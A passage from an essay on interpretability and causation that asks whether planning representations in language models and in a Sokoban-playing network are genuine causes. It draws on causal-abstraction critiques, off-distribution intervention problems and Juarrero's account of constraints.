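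In practice, the two sides of the equation seldom agree in every case. A simple description of Gemma-3-27B could be that the sound stored at the line break determines the rhyme. When Ma and Rui replaced the state there at the best layer, between 40% and 90% of lines took the new rhyme, depending on the pair of prompts. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) recommend separating the inputs on which a description works from those on which it fails, because a single average hides the difference. A plan might be the right explanation for only some couplets.

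The most serious criticism concerns the translation between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions *any* network that solves a task matches *any* algorithm for it. They also tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". With a flexible enough translation, models with random parameters matched a proposed algorithm on 100% of the interventions, although they couldn't do the task. The translation itself was solving the task, much as a powerful probe can solve a problem that the network hasn't solved. When the translation was restricted to linear maps, such as rotations, the match came close to perfect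 only once the model had finished training.

Allowing only linear maps avoids this result, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and some small networks are known not to. Geiger and colleagues instead accept that a network carries out all these algorithms in a minimal sense, but deny that each is therefore a good explanation. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do in cases that were not used to find the translation.

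Haiku provides an example of such a prediction. Lindsey and colleagues found that a feature that helps the model add numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year 1995, apparently because the model works out the year by adding the volume number to 1959. When they replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. A description of the feature based on simple sums had correctly predicted how the intervention would affect a list of references. The "green" feature similarly supports describing the rhyme as planned, because it came from one poem and worked in others.

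Behaviour alone can't replace these tests. In a small image task, *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) examined networks whose accuracy on ordinary images didn't show which description they followed. Predictions from the intended description were wrong for 52% of the interventions.

But interventions can mislead too. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common methods often produce activations the network would never reach by itself. Suppose the network's natural states all lie within a circle of radius $r$. Combining the first coordinate of $(r,0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0,r)$ gives $(r,r)$, which is outside the circle, at a distance of $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. Such a state may be harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but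 it may activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues mention Lindsey and colleagues' work as a possible case, since it multiplied some features by as much as 15.

A description that passes every test may not be the only correct one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a circuit counts as a description of itself, and that choosing a different level of detail gives a different description. This is a problem for the view that the plan must be *the* cause of the line, but less of one if the plan only has to be one of its causes, as the milder version of proportionality suggests.

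### Wholes and their parts

None of this shows that a plan acts on the activations that make it up. When a goalkeeper shouts and the defenders move, one player has influenced the others, but the team hasn't acted on its members. Likewise, when the state at the line break influences later words, one part of the computation is affecting later parts.

Patching the five attention heads in Gemma-3-27B together redirected the rhyme, though patching one alone did not. This is a joint effect of the heads on the rhyme, not a downward effect of the group on the heads that make it up.

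Within a forward pass, no result feeds back into an earlier step, so a plan can't alter the activations it consists of. Researchers change the plan from "rabbit" to "green" by changing those activations, just as you change a word by changing its letters. The new plan consists of the new activations and doesn't cause them.

The philosopher Alicia Juarrero argues in *Dynamics in Action* (1999) that a goal can act as a *constraint*, a cause that changes how likely the parts of a system are to do one thing or another rather than pushing them. For example, when a pan of oil is heated evenly from below, its molecules can form rolling currents. The molecules produce the current, but once it exists, each molecule is much more likely to move with it than against it. Juarrero thinks intentions similarly organise the processes that carry them out.

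In its strongest form, this view holds that the organisation at one time can limit what the parts do next, and their behaviour can then maintain the organisation. The whole doesn't have to act on its parts at the same moment. The view also doesn't need an extra force, because the laws governing each molecule may allow many movements, while the current explains why so many molecules make the same one. A constraint would thus explain why the parts keep fitting together when individual parts change, which a list of separate pushes doesn't explain.

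The plan at Haiku's line break is a poor example of such a system. It constrains later words, but they can't maintain it, because the activations at earlier positions stay fixed as the text grows. A better candidate would be a plan the network represents again at each new word. Researchers could erase that plan at one position and see whether the network rebuilds it at the next. If it did so using what remained of the plan, and not just the first line, that would be some evidence for Juarrero's view.

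The Sokoban network is closer to her examples because it keeps updating its plan, and the arrows on its map depend on one another. But most of what researchers know about the network suggests that these influences are local. Routes grow from square to square, and the effect of a wall spreads back along a route in the same way. If researchers erased one arrow and it returned, its neighbours could have restored it without any influence from the route as a whole.

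To test for more than this, researchers could keep an arrow and its surroundings the same while changing a distant part of the route. They would then check whether the arrow changed before the effect could have spread to it through the squares in between. This could happen, because each layer also receives a summary of the whole board. If $a_j$ is the arrow's activation, $n_j$ the activations around it and $g$ the overall shape of the route, the result to look for is

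$$P(a_j^{t+1} \mid a_j^t, n_j^t, g^t) \neq P(a_j^{t+1} \mid a_j^t, n_j^t)$$

A difference would show that the overall route affects its parts in a way their immediate surroundings don't explain. But the board summary is itself a set of numbers that the network computes from other numbers. Once we include it among the causes, knowing $g$ doesn't help us predict what the arrow will do. Juarrero could still say that the route explains why the separate updates fit together, and this may well be true. The route would then be a useful and perhaps proportional cause of what happens next, but it would have no effect on the activations beyond that of the network's ordinary operations.
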